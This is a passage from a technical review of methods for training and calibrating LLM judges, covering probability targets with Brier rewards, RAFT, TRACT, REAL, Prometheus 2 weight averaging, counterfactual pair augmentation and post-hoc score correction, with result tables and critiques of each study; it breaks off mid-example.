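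Both formats may also distort a common underlying judgment. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the internal computations of five open-weight models on five judging tasks. They found that a shared part of the network computes a continuous signal of quality, and that separate, fragile pathways turn it into the requested format. Developers should then be able to read the signal directly instead of training one format to imitate the other. However, the paper's main example contrasts a 1-to-5 rating with a true-or-false label, and both apply to a single answer. In a comparison, the model must weigh two answers at once, so it may not draw on the same signal.

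## The case for training on probabilities and score distances

When a judge can only answer "A" or "B", its answer can't show that a comparison is close, and neither can a training label that records only the winner. Similarly, ordinary SFT treats rating digits as unrelated tokens, even though a 4 is much closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Several researchers conclude that such labels are the wrong target, and that a judge should learn what share of people prefer an answer, or how far a score is from the correct one.

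### The share of people who prefer an answer

Li and colleagues describe a comparison by its preference probability, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer B:

$$p^*(x) = \Pr_{h \sim p(h)}\left[\,B \succ A \mid x, h\,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt with its two answers, h is an annotator and p(h) is the population the annotators come from. If 70 in 100 annotators prefer B, p* is 0.7. The judge writes its estimate of p* as a number between 0 and 1, with or without reasoning first. This takes only one run of the judge, whereas counting votes among sampled verdicts takes many.

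Training on probabilities and score distances gives a close pair a definite right answer, although it never compares the pair's two orders. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. If the judge is rewarded for matching one person's vote, "A" and "B" earn the same reward on average, so picking the first slot in both orders doesn't lower its average reward. If the judge has to state a probability, it does best by writing 0.5 in both orders, and any lean towards the first slot lowers its reward.

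### Ten votes per pair, or one

When several people have voted on each pair, the judge can learn the probability through SFT. Li and colleagues average the votes, write the average into the target text and train the judge to reproduce it. The average is only an estimate of the true probability p*, with variance p*(1 − p*)/m for m votes. With ten votes and a p* of 0.7, it is typically off by about 0.14.

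Most datasets have only one vote per pair. For these, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability:

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

The judge's stated probability is p, and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 if not. An output without a readable number earns 0. One vote can't show that a pair splits 70 to 30, but across many votes the reward is still highest for a judge that writes 0.7:

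| Judge's probability for B | Reward if the vote is B (70%) | Reward if the vote is A (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In general, the average reward is

$$1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (p - p^*)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the judge, and it is zero when p equals p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Squaring the error is essential because, with a reward of 1 − |p − y|, the average for the same pair would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and the judge would do best by reporting p = 1.

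The Brier reward also favours a judge that reports the same probability each time. If the true probability is 0.7, a judge that always reports 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.79. A judge that reports 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half earns an average of 0.75, even though its reports also average 0.7.

Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual vote. Like the Brier reward, it is proper, but a judge that gives a probability of 0.999 receives −6.9 if the vote goes the other way, while the Brier reward never falls below 0. The logarithmic reward did worse on most measures. They attribute this to unstable training caused by these large penalties.

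Both rewards need the votes of individual people. If a dataset records only the majority verdict, as many do, the rewards push the judge towards certainty, just as SFT does.

Standard GRPO can also push a judge trained on the Brier reward towards overconfidence, because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose that, for the 70–30 pair, a judge gives the probability of a B vote as 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. Both are equally far from 0.7, so both receive an average reward of 0.78. All the outputs in a group are scored against the same vote. When that vote is B, 0.8 gets an advantage of +1 and 0.6 gets −1, and when it is A the signs reverse. Because B votes are more common, the advantage averages +0.4 for 0.8 and −0.4 for 0.6, so training favours the overconfident answer. Without the division, both advantages average zero.

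*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trains a model on a judge's probabilities and leaves out the division so that the rewards keep their own scale. The proof by Li and colleagues concerns the average reward and doesn't cover the division. If Li and colleagues kept the division, it may have limited how well their judges learned the probabilities.

### Results for Gemma and Qwen

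Li and colleagues trained judges with each method on about 50,000 votes. SFT used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. They tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. "Raw probabilities" are those the untrained model gives to the tokens "A" and "B". Temperature scaling divides the scores behind those probabilities by a constant fitted on held-out labels, which makes the model more or less confident without changing which answer it favours.

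| Method | Squared error against vote share | Agreement with majority | Calibration error | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 0.1162 | 80.74% | 0.1285 | 79.63% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.74% | 0.0827 | 79.63% |
| SFT on averaged votes | 0.0972 | 83.14% | 0.0972 | 83.75% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.06% | 0.0879 | 89.26% |

Temperature scaling has the lowest calibration error, although it requires no training of the judge and changes no verdicts. Even the untrained model had a slightly lower calibration error (0.0869) than the model trained with reinforcement learning when the untrained model reasoned before stating a probability. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, reinforcement learning had the lowest calibration error, 0.1015 against 0.1529 for temperature scaling.

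However, Li and colleagues compute calibration error against the majority verdict instead of the individual votes. If B gets 70% of the votes on every pair, a judge that correctly gives B a probability of 0.7 would have a calibration error of 0.3, because the majority verdict is always B. Squared error against the vote share is a better test of what this training is meant to achieve.

Reinforcement learning narrowly performs best on that measure. Its typical error, the square root of the squared error, is about 28 percentage points, compared with 29 for temperature scaling and 34 for the raw probabilities. Noise in the ten votes explains little of this error, since a perfect judge would have a squared error of at most 0.025. The trained judge has a larger advantage in its verdicts, which agree with the majority 6.3 percentage points more often than the temperature-scaled judge's and stay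 the same after a swap 9.6 points more often.

The average size of the symmetry deviation also fell, from 0.19 before training to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. Qwen improved more, with order consistency rising from 65.29% to 90.07%.

SFT on averaged votes was less reliable. When the training targets included reasoning, Gemma's order consistency was 78.03%, down from 80.94% when it reasoned without training. The same SFT raised Qwen's consistency from 63.99% to 83.35%. Consistency evidently depends on how well the judge learns the target as well as on the target's quality.

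### Whose preferences, and compared with what

Gemini-2.5-Flash, not people, cast the votes in this experiment. For each vote it took a randomly chosen role, such as safety advocate, champion of concise writing or everyday user. The everyday user role had four times the weight of any other. The "population" is therefore one model following seven instructions. The results show that a judge can learn to predict a mixture of opinions, but human disagreement may be harder to predict.

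Li and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, collecting one vote on each of many prompts works better than collecting ten votes on each of fewer prompts. Their main comparison changes both the training method and the number of prompts, so it can't separate the two effects. In a further test on Qwen, they applied reinforcement learning to the 5,000 prompts used for SFT, with averaged votes as labels. This worked better than no training but worse than reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts, so the variety of prompts seems to matter.

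A more serious gap is the lack of a judge trained on plain verdicts with the same prompts. All the other models in the main comparison are untrained, so the improvement could be due to the probabilities or just to training on 50,000 labelled prompts. Li and colleagues also used swap augmentation, which can improve consistency by itself. In J4R, ordinary GRPO on pairs in both orders, without any probabilities, raised consistency about as much as Gemma's rose here, though on different pairs.

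Both models were also general instruction-tuned models that had not been through SFT on judgments. The experiment therefore shows that this training can turn a general model into a judge, but it did not test whether the training can fix a judge already trained with SFT.

### Tests against human labels

On the PandaLM test set, where three people labelled each of about 1,000 pairs, the trained Gemma agreed with the human majority 73.17% of the time, compared with 66.47% for GPT-4 and 65.07% for JudgeLM-7B. Gemma's macro-F1, in which ties count for a third, was only 62.20%, barely above JudgeLM's 61.92%. Several of the trained judges, including Gemma after SFT without reasoning, had a macro-F1 near 50% despite agreeing with people on about 70% of pairs. These judges probably missed most of the ties, which a judge rarely has reason to predict when it outputs probabilities.

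This test uses only the majority verdict, so it doesn't check whether the judge's probabilities match the way people split. In a smaller test that comes closer to doing so, Li and colleagues had Qwen-based judges estimate how often people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 on 900 chatbot prompts. The true rate was 43.4%, and the estimates from different methods ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%. The trained judges were more accurate than the others, but even the best estimate, 36.6%, was almost seven points too low. Errors on individual pairs can also cancel out in an overall rate.

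Training for disagreement might harm a judge on questions with one correct answer. On JudgeBench, the trained Qwen scored 44.86% and the trained Gemma 46.57%, but Li and colleagues don't report scores for these models before training. J4R reports that the same Qwen model scored 38.86% untrained and 52.29% after training on reasoning problems. If the two papers used the same scoring method, training on preferences did not harm Qwen on these questions, but training on relevant problems with known answers helps more.

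### Other ways to get probabilities

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the judge so that its probabilities for the possible labels match the proportions in which human annotators chose them. The training loss combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, with ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps training stable. The method also perturbs the target distributions during training so that the judge is more robust to imperfect ones. It needs several annotations per item, an expense that Li and colleagues' single-vote reward avoids.

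Recent models may not need training to state sensible probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AggreFact, a benchmark for judging whether a text is faithful to its source. A better prompt alone cut calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Faithfulness is a factual question, however, and predicting how people divide on a matter of taste may be harder.

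The accuracy of a judge's probabilities matters when they serve as a reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model using a judge's probability that a mathematical answer was correct as the reward. Their judge, which has a separately trained output layer and a correction fitted afterwards, had a calibration error of 0.074 on the small model's answers, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but using ordinary token probabilities. On problems that the small model mostly failed, however, the better judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. A judge can therefore be well calibrated overall but overconfident on the hardest problems, where a misleading reward is most likely to do harm.

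### Distance between scores

When the target text is "0.7", the loss in Li and colleagues' SFT treats "0.6" and "0.1" as equally wrong, because each has one wrong digit. Their Brier reward avoids this problem. Judges that give ratings also have it whenever they are trained with cross-entropy, the token-by-token loss of ordinary SFT.

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, call their solution RAFT. It takes the probability that the model gives to each possible score, computes the expected score, and penalizes the squared distance from the correct score y*:

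$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot P_\theta(k \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}} = (\hat{y} - y^*)^2$$

For example, two judges might rate an answer that deserves a 5. Both give the correct score a probability of 0.6, but they place the remaining 0.4 differently:

| Remaining probability | Cross-entropy loss | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 4, a miss by one | 0.51 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
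| On 1, a miss by four | 0.51 | 3.4 | 2.56 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the 0.6 and can't tell the judges apart. The squared error is 16 times larger for the second judge.

If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the expected score is the probability of a 1, and the RAFT loss is the Brier score. With five scores, RAFT fits only the average, not the spread. A judge that gives 1 and 5 equal probability has an expected score of 3 and no loss on an answer whose target score is 3. Lukasik and colleagues prove that a model can reach the best possible expected scores by assigning probability to only the lowest and highest scores. RAFT therefore accounts for the distance between scores but doesn't teach a judge whether people agreed on a 3 or were split between 1 and 5.

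The main tests of RAFT involved predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its text and predicting how similar two sentences are, rather than judging tasks. On reviews of wireless products, Gemma-2-9B's typical error was 0.78 stars after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.45 after RAFT. The gap was much smaller on sentence similarity, at 0.58 against 0.51. A separate output layer trained with squared error did almost as well as RAFT on both tasks, with errors of 0.46 and 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the squared-error loss.

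### TRACT: adding written reasoning

RAFT produces a score immediately, but judges usually write a critique first. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combine the two by adding the squared error on the score to the cross-entropy loss on the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,(\hat{y}(x, s) - y^*)^2 - \log P_\theta(s, y^* \mid x)$$

The written reasoning is s, and λ sets the weight of the squared error. The expected score now depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt. The judge is trained with GPT-4's reasoning, but in use it has to score answers from its own. After a first round of training, its typical error on its training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 with its own.

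Chiang and colleagues therefore train twice. They have the first judge write new reasoning for every training example, replace its scores with the original correct ones, and train the original model again on this data. The final judge's error is 0.45 whether it uses the reasoning it trained on or its own.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the 100,000 rated responses from Prometheus and measured how well its scores correlated with reference scores on four test sets. The table shows the separate effects of the training loss, the source of the reasoning and the way the judge reports its score.

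| Loss on the score | Reasoning in training | Reported score | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written digit | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Written digit | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
| Squared error added | GPT-4's | Expected score | 0.556 |
| Squared error added (TRACT) | The model's own | Expected score | 0.650 |

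TRACT's correlation was 0.093 higher than ordinary SFT's, and about 0.10 higher on Llama-3.1-8B. But much of the benefit doesn't require a new loss. With the model's own reasoning and ordinary cross-entropy, reporting the expected score instead of the written digit raised the correlation by 0.096. Training on squared error added another 0.033. Written reasoning helped only modestly, since RAFT without any reasoning came within 0.027 of TRACT.

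TRACT's scores also varied little when the judge wrote several critiques of the same answer, and averaging the scores brought almost no improvement. Averaging helped an ordinary judge, but even with several critiques it still performed worse than TRACT did with one. TRACT's low variation is useful for consistency because noise in single ratings causes some of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons. Chiang and colleagues didn't measure those conflicts directly.

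### REAL: rewarding the reasoning that leads to good scores

TRACT copies all of the first judge's reasoning, good or bad. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to tell the two apart. For each answer, the judge writes several critiques, and each critique c earns

$$r = -(\hat{y}(x, c) - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log P_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$$

The first term penalizes distance from the correct score, and the second rewards confidence in that exact score. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the model. Here it depends on the model's own probabilities, so changing the weights changes the reward itself. The gradient then has two parts:

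$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\nabla \log P_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla r \,\right]$$

The first part raises the probability of critiques that lead to accurate scores. The second adjusts the score that follows a given critique, much as TRACT does.

Suppose the correct score is 5 and the judge writes "5" after each of two critiques, but its expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70. A reward based only on the written digit treats the critiques alike, whether it checks for an exact match or uses squared error. REAL uses the expected scores, which give squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.09, so the judge can still learn to prefer the first critique.

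Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data as TRACT and used the same four test sets. All the correlations below use expected scores. The Mistral run of REAL started from TRACT, and the Qwen runs started from RAFT.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Mistral, a short warm-up) | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| RAFT | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | not run |
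| Reinforcement learning, exact score only | 0.641 | 0.632 | not run |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

Unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, this one tests a repair after supervised training and includes reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward. That reward added at most 0.013 to the supervised judges, while REAL added 0.047 to TRACT on Mistral. REAL also reduced that judge's typical error from 1.10 to 0.97 points, so its scores moved closer to the reference scale as well as ranking answers better. Starting from supervised training helped too, as REAL reached just 0.588 when it started from the Mistral model that had only had a warm-up.

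REAL's gains came on unfamiliar material. On Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, it did slightly worse than TRACT with both smaller models. On MT Bench, its correlation with Mistral as the base model rose from 0.521 to 0.593.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward based on the written digit. The correlation on Mistral was only 0.634, so rewarding close scores instead of only exact ones wasn't enough. They attribute REAL's success to combining a probability-based reward with the two-part gradient, but their tests suggest that the reward contributed more. The correlation was still 0.673 when they removed the second part of the gradient, and 0.667 when they gave it the full weight that the formula implies. The best result came from a weight of just 0.01.

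REAL also needs enough critiques per answer to compare. Its correlation was 0.637 with four critiques, barely above TRACT's, and 0.679 with 16. J4R also needed large groups.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the baselines vary between papers. Chiang and colleagues report 0.623 for RAFT on Mistral, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.556 in their own run. That gap is larger than REAL's advantage over TRACT. Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers, and differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

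Supervised training also made the judge less accurate on FLASK, a test of specific skills, and REAL only partly reversed the loss. The untrained Qwen3-32B had a rank correlation of 0.604 with the reference scores. RAFT lowered it to 0.529, and REAL brought it back to 0.586. On ArenaHard 2.0, a newer set of 750 prompts, the Mistral version of REAL agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 prompts, depending on which model's answers it judged, while TRACT agreed on 56 to 85. REAL had the higher count for every model judged, but both methods' counts are very low.

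These papers measure accuracy, and none reports whether a judge's ratings agree with its comparisons. Expected scores should at least remove many of the ties that cause these disagreements, because two answers that both get a "4" will rarely have the same expected score.

REAL can also compare two answers by predicting the difference between their ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, adding 5 to each difference so that every target fell between 1 and 9. On three sets of preference pairs, REAL was 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than TRACT. This format makes it easy to test whether the order of the answers affects the judge, since a judge that predicts 7 for a pair should predict 3 when the answers are swapped. However, they report only accuracy on these pairs.

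## The case for better supervised data without a later stage

A training label of "bad" doesn't specify why the answer is bad. The answer might be wrong, rude and too long, and a judge that learns to penalize length will still match many of the labels but misjudge short answers that are wrong. Some researchers therefore attribute to the data many of the faults that others try to repair after supervised training, and argue that supervised examples can be built to show what decides the verdict. J4R's finding that further SFT lowered accuracy doesn't settle whether better data would be enough, because its training texts came from a teacher that judged barely better than its student.

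### Averaging a rating judge and a comparison judge

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted one judge that could both rate and compare. They reused the data behind the first Prometheus, which has 20,000 instructions with five answers each, one for every score from 1 to 5. Any two of the five make a comparison with a known winner, which gave them 200,000 pairs, and GPT-4 wrote a new critique for each. They trained one copy of a model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then averaged the weights. In its simplest form, the average is

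$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{rating}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{comparison}}$$

The table compares this with training a single model on both formats. The rating results are correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the comparison results measure agreement with human preferences. Each number is an average over three benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B, ratings | Mistral-7B, comparisons | Mixtral-8x7B, ratings | Mixtral-8x7B, comparisons |
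|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.06% | 0.541 | 74.56% |
| The tested format only | 0.539 | 72.61% | 0.625 | 75.36% |
| Both formats together | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Averaged weights | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Joint training made the ratings worse than training on ratings alone, while averaging improved both formats. (The 0.624 may be slightly too high. One of its three components appears elsewhere in the paper as 0.617 instead of 0.659, which would make the average 0.610.)

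Averaging can help just by cancelling random errors, so Kim and colleagues also averaged two rating judges trained with different random seeds. The pair scored 0.517, worse than the 0.539 of a single rating judge. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining the formats.

### Counterfactual pairs

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, reached the opposite conclusion about joint training. They wanted small judges that check an AI agent's individual steps against one yes-or-no criterion. They added pairs of oppositely labelled answers to the same question, because labelled answers to different questions differ in many ways at once.

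One of their examples starts with a user who asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives advice on doing it, and its label is "fails" on a safety criterion. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. Here it refuses and offers advice on protecting one's belongings.
2. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, acts as auditor. It compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair survives only if it picks the refusal both times. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
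3. The pair enters the training set in both orders, as in swap augmentation, alongside the original rating example.
4. Each example gives reasons before the verdict. These come from the student model whenever it can reach the correct verdict, and from DeepSeek-R1 when it can't.
5. The student trains on ratings and comparisons together, with ordinary SFT. In use, it only rates single answers.

Zangooei and colleagues intend the two answers to match in style, length and topic, so that they differ only on the criterion. But in the pickpocketing pair, one answer is advice and the other is a longer, polite refusal, so a judge could tell them apart by the words "I cannot". The auditor checks which answer meets the criterion, but the procedure includes no check that the answers otherwise match.

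### When joint training beats averaging

Each format has its own best setting of the model's weights. Moving away from that setting raises the loss steeply in some directions and barely at all in others, a property called curvature. Averaging moves the weights by the same fraction in every direction. Joint training gives more say to whichever format has the steeper loss. For a single direction, considered separately from the others, the joint optimum is approximately

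$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_r\,\theta_r + (1-w)\,h_c\,\theta_c}{w\,h_r + (1-w)\,h_c}$$

Here θ_r and θ_c are the best settings for ratings and comparisons, h_r and h_c are the curvatures, and w is the share of ratings in the training data. Suppose the data are half ratings, and that ratings favour a setting of 0 and comparisons a setting of 1:

| What the direction controls | Curvature for ratings | Curvature for comparisons | Joint training | Equal averaging |
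|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to style | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity to the criterion | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Joint training keeps the first setting close to the value that best fits the ratings and lets the comparisons determine the second. If the curvatures were equal, both methods would give 0.5.

Training on comparisons can still harm a judge that will only rate answers, by pulling it away from the best settings for rating. Zangooei and colleagues argue that counterfactual pairs mostly avoid this. A judge that labels both answers correctly also compares them correctly, so the two formats should have nearly the same best settings. If the two answers in a pair differ only on the criterion, the comparison loss should also be steep in the directions that control the criterion and flat elsewhere.

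Averaging has a different advantage. Each judge has random errors because its training data are limited, and independent errors partly cancel. Under the same approximation, the best weight for the rating judge is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\rho)\times\text{noise}}{\text{gap}}$$

The noise is the loss from limited data, the gap is how much worse ratings get when we move all the way to the comparison judge's setting, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If the noise and gap are equal and the errors are independent, the rating judge should get a weight of 0.67. If ρ is 0.9, the weight rises to 0.92, and averaging hardly helps. Counterfactual pairs come from the same items as the ratings, so their errors should be strongly correlated.

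This doesn't explain Prometheus 2 very well. Kim and colleagues built its comparison pairs from answers they had already rated, although Zangooei and colleagues describe the rating and comparison data as disjoint, which would make the errors independent. A more likely difference is that Prometheus 2 paired answers of different quality that could differ in many respects, so its comparisons didn't isolate a criterion.

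### Results on six criteria

Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The table gives macro-F1 on new answers rated one at a time. For the averaged judges, it shows the best of three weightings.

| Criterion | Untrained | Ratings only | Averaged weights | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
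| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Unsafe help | 76.4 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training gave the best results on every criterion, but ordinary ratings accounted for 13.4 of the 15.9 points gained. Training on comparisons alone averaged only 75.9. A judge can learn which of two answers is better without learning the threshold between a pass and a fail.

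The averaged judges did best on every criterion when the rating judge had a weight of 0.75, the highest weight tested. According to the analysis, the best weight for data like these is closer to 1, so a fairer test would have included 0.9.

The 2.5-point gain over ratings alone rests on one training run per condition. The joint judge also saw almost twice as many examples (1,790 instead of 900 for AI-written text, for instance) over the same number of passes through the data. Zangooei and colleagues didn't try adding the new answers as ordinary labelled ratings, so the gain might come from the comparisons or just from more answers close to the borderline.

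Each adapter handles one narrow criterion, which is much easier than general judging. The judges also never compare answers in use, so the results don't measure order consistency or whether ratings and comparisons agree. Zangooei and colleagues note that their pairs would suit DPO or GRPO without changes, but they did not test this. Their experiment is good evidence that better data can make ratings more accurate, but not that such data make a later stage unnecessary.

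### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same human labels

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) did compare the two kinds of training. Its dataset has 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish. At least three people graded each pair from 1 to 5 on how well the answers matched what a native speaker would write, in fluency, tone, local tone or local facts. The graders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84.

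The judge sees both answers and grades each one, and the higher grade determines its preference. Without any training, grading the answers together instead of separately raised Qwen3-4B's agreement with human preferences from 40.54% to 57.13%.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two models on about 4,400 pairs, with both answer orders in the data. SFT trained the judge to output the two grades directly. Reinforcement learning used GRPO and had the judge write its reasoning first. The judge earned 1 point for each exact grade, 0.5 for each grade off by one, and another point if the two grades implied the right preference. They tested the judges on nearly 1,800 other pairs.

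| Training | Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 | Qwen3-4B, preferences | Llama4-Scout, macro-F1 | Llama4-Scout, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.46 | 57.13% | 36.11 | 56.25% |
| SFT | 33.44 | 53.68% | 44.17 | 60.08% |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.44 | 60.02% | 45.62 | 62.60% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 39.33 | 58.78% | 45.82 | 61.10% |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT on both models. On Qwen3-4B, it led by 6.0 points in macro-F1 and 6.3 points on preferences, and SFT made the model worse. On Llama4-Scout, it led by only 1.5 and 2.5 points, and SFT alone produced about 85% of the gain in macro-F1.

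These results count against the idea that good labels are enough, since the labels are careful human grades. But the labels don't include the reasons for the grades, and SFT didn't train the judges to reason. Qwen3-4B normally reasons before it answers and Llama4-Scout doesn't, which probably explains why SFT hurt only Qwen. After SFT, models tended to copy the prompt's placeholder for reasoning instead of writing any, so reinforcement learning had little reasoning to improve.

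When Qwen3-4B graded one answer at a time, SFT instead did slightly better than reinforcement learning, with a macro-F1 of 30.26 against 28.87 and agreement with 41.17% of preferences against 39.86%. These gaps are small, but Zangooei and colleagues use their judges in this setting, and reinforcement learning shows no clear advantage there.

The choice of reward also mattered. When reinforcement learning gave points only for exact grades, Qwen3-4B reached 37.11 and 58.27%, an improvement of less than half its eventual gain on each measure. Adding partial credit for near misses without the preference bonus cut agreement on preferences to 51.47%, perhaps because it encouraged safe middle grades, which led to ties. The bonus depends on both grades at once, which the loss in ordinary SFT can't express, so researchers who favour a later stage can fairly argue that better labels don't replace it.

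### SFT with reasoning, then reinforcement learning

Those researchers also have evidence from SFT that includes reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge biomedical answers. They made pairs by introducing errors into answers with a known solution. One pair differs only in the body weight used in a kidney-function calculation, which is 52.7 instead of 52.35 kilograms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the judgments for SFT, and the team kept only those with the correct verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts on pairs from the same pool.

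SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best judge, with an average accuracy of 81%. On the two tasks with partly correct answers, accuracy rose from 75% before training to 84%. The judge was also more consistent. Over three runs of the same prompt, it was right in some runs and wrong in others on about 5% of pairs, down from 8% before training.

Reinforcement learning without SFT left the judge six points less accurate than the untrained model. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the model needs domain knowledge before reinforcement learning. Another possible cause is that they sampled only five judgments per pair, while J4R needed 32 to do well. Either way, their results favour using both stages but cover only one small model.

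### Learning from reasons and from the judge's own successes

If labels leave out what decides a verdict, supplying the annotators' reasons should help most where the criteria are debatable. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* tests this. The judge writes a judgment. A second copy of the model, which has also read an annotator's one- or two-sentence reason, predicts each next word of the same text. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the second copy's.

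The two copies differed most where the judge named its criteria, in words that made up 0.4% of the tokens but 11.1% of the total difference. For example, when an annotator had called an answer "difficult to read", the informed copy was almost certain to name readability as a criterion. The resulting judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate on subjective questions than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts, while reinforcement learning remained competitive on objective ones. This supports the diagnosis behind better data, although the judge learns from text it writes during training instead of a fixed set of examples.

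Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, stay closer to ordinary SFT and use far more data, with 2.5 million examples across five kinds of judging. They have the judge write four judgments for each example, keep one that reaches the correct verdict, and drop the example if none does. They then fine-tune the judge on what remains and repeat the process with the updated judge on new examples. J4R's comparison did not include a run of this kind.

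The larger judge, FARE-20B, was right in both answer orders on 64.29% of JudgeBench pairs and 57.05% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs. The 70-billion-parameter J1, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 60.00% on JudgeBench. Much of FARE-20B's accuracy came from the model it was trained from, gpt-oss-20B, which already scored 59.43% and 50.51%. Training added 4.9 and 6.5 points. Supervised training can therefore make a judge right in both orders more often, without any reward that links the two orders.

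It used much more data than J4R to do so. About a third of its examples, or roughly 800,000, were comparison pairs, while J4R gained 7.7 and 7.4 points on the same benchmarks from about 10,000. The starting models differ, and a weaker judge has more room to improve, so these results don't show exactly how much more data one method needs than the other. Xu and colleagues chose their method partly because reinforcement learning is expensive to run on millions of examples.

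## The case for correcting scores without retraining the judge

Improving a judge with better data still requires training it again, and many of the strongest judges are closed models whose weights outside developers can't change. Some researchers therefore leave the judge unchanged and fit a small correction to its scores.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (November 2026) points out that a fine-tuned judge needs a new training run whenever the rubric, subject or underlying model changes. Fitting one of the corrections it tested took less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Scores from a frozen judge also stay comparable over time, at least while the provider keeps the same version running. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports gains on 29 tasks from a correction that needs only a small set of labels and no access to the judge's token probabilities. *Rulers* (2026)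 corrects scores to the human scale and combines this with a fixed rubric and scoring based on evidence from the text.

### Three ways to map judge scores to human scores

With an anchor set, the simplest method is linear correction. It fits a straight line, g(j) = α + βj, that minimizes the squared distance between the corrected judge scores and the human scores. Isotonic regression instead takes the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Quantile matching ignores which judge score belongs to which human score and compares only the two distributions:

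$$g(j) = \hat F_H^{-1}\bigl(\hat F_J(j)\bigr)$$

Here F̂_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j. The inverse F̂_H⁻¹ then returns the lowest human score with at least that share of human scores at or below it.

Suppose a judge and a person have each scored the same ten answers from 1 to 5:

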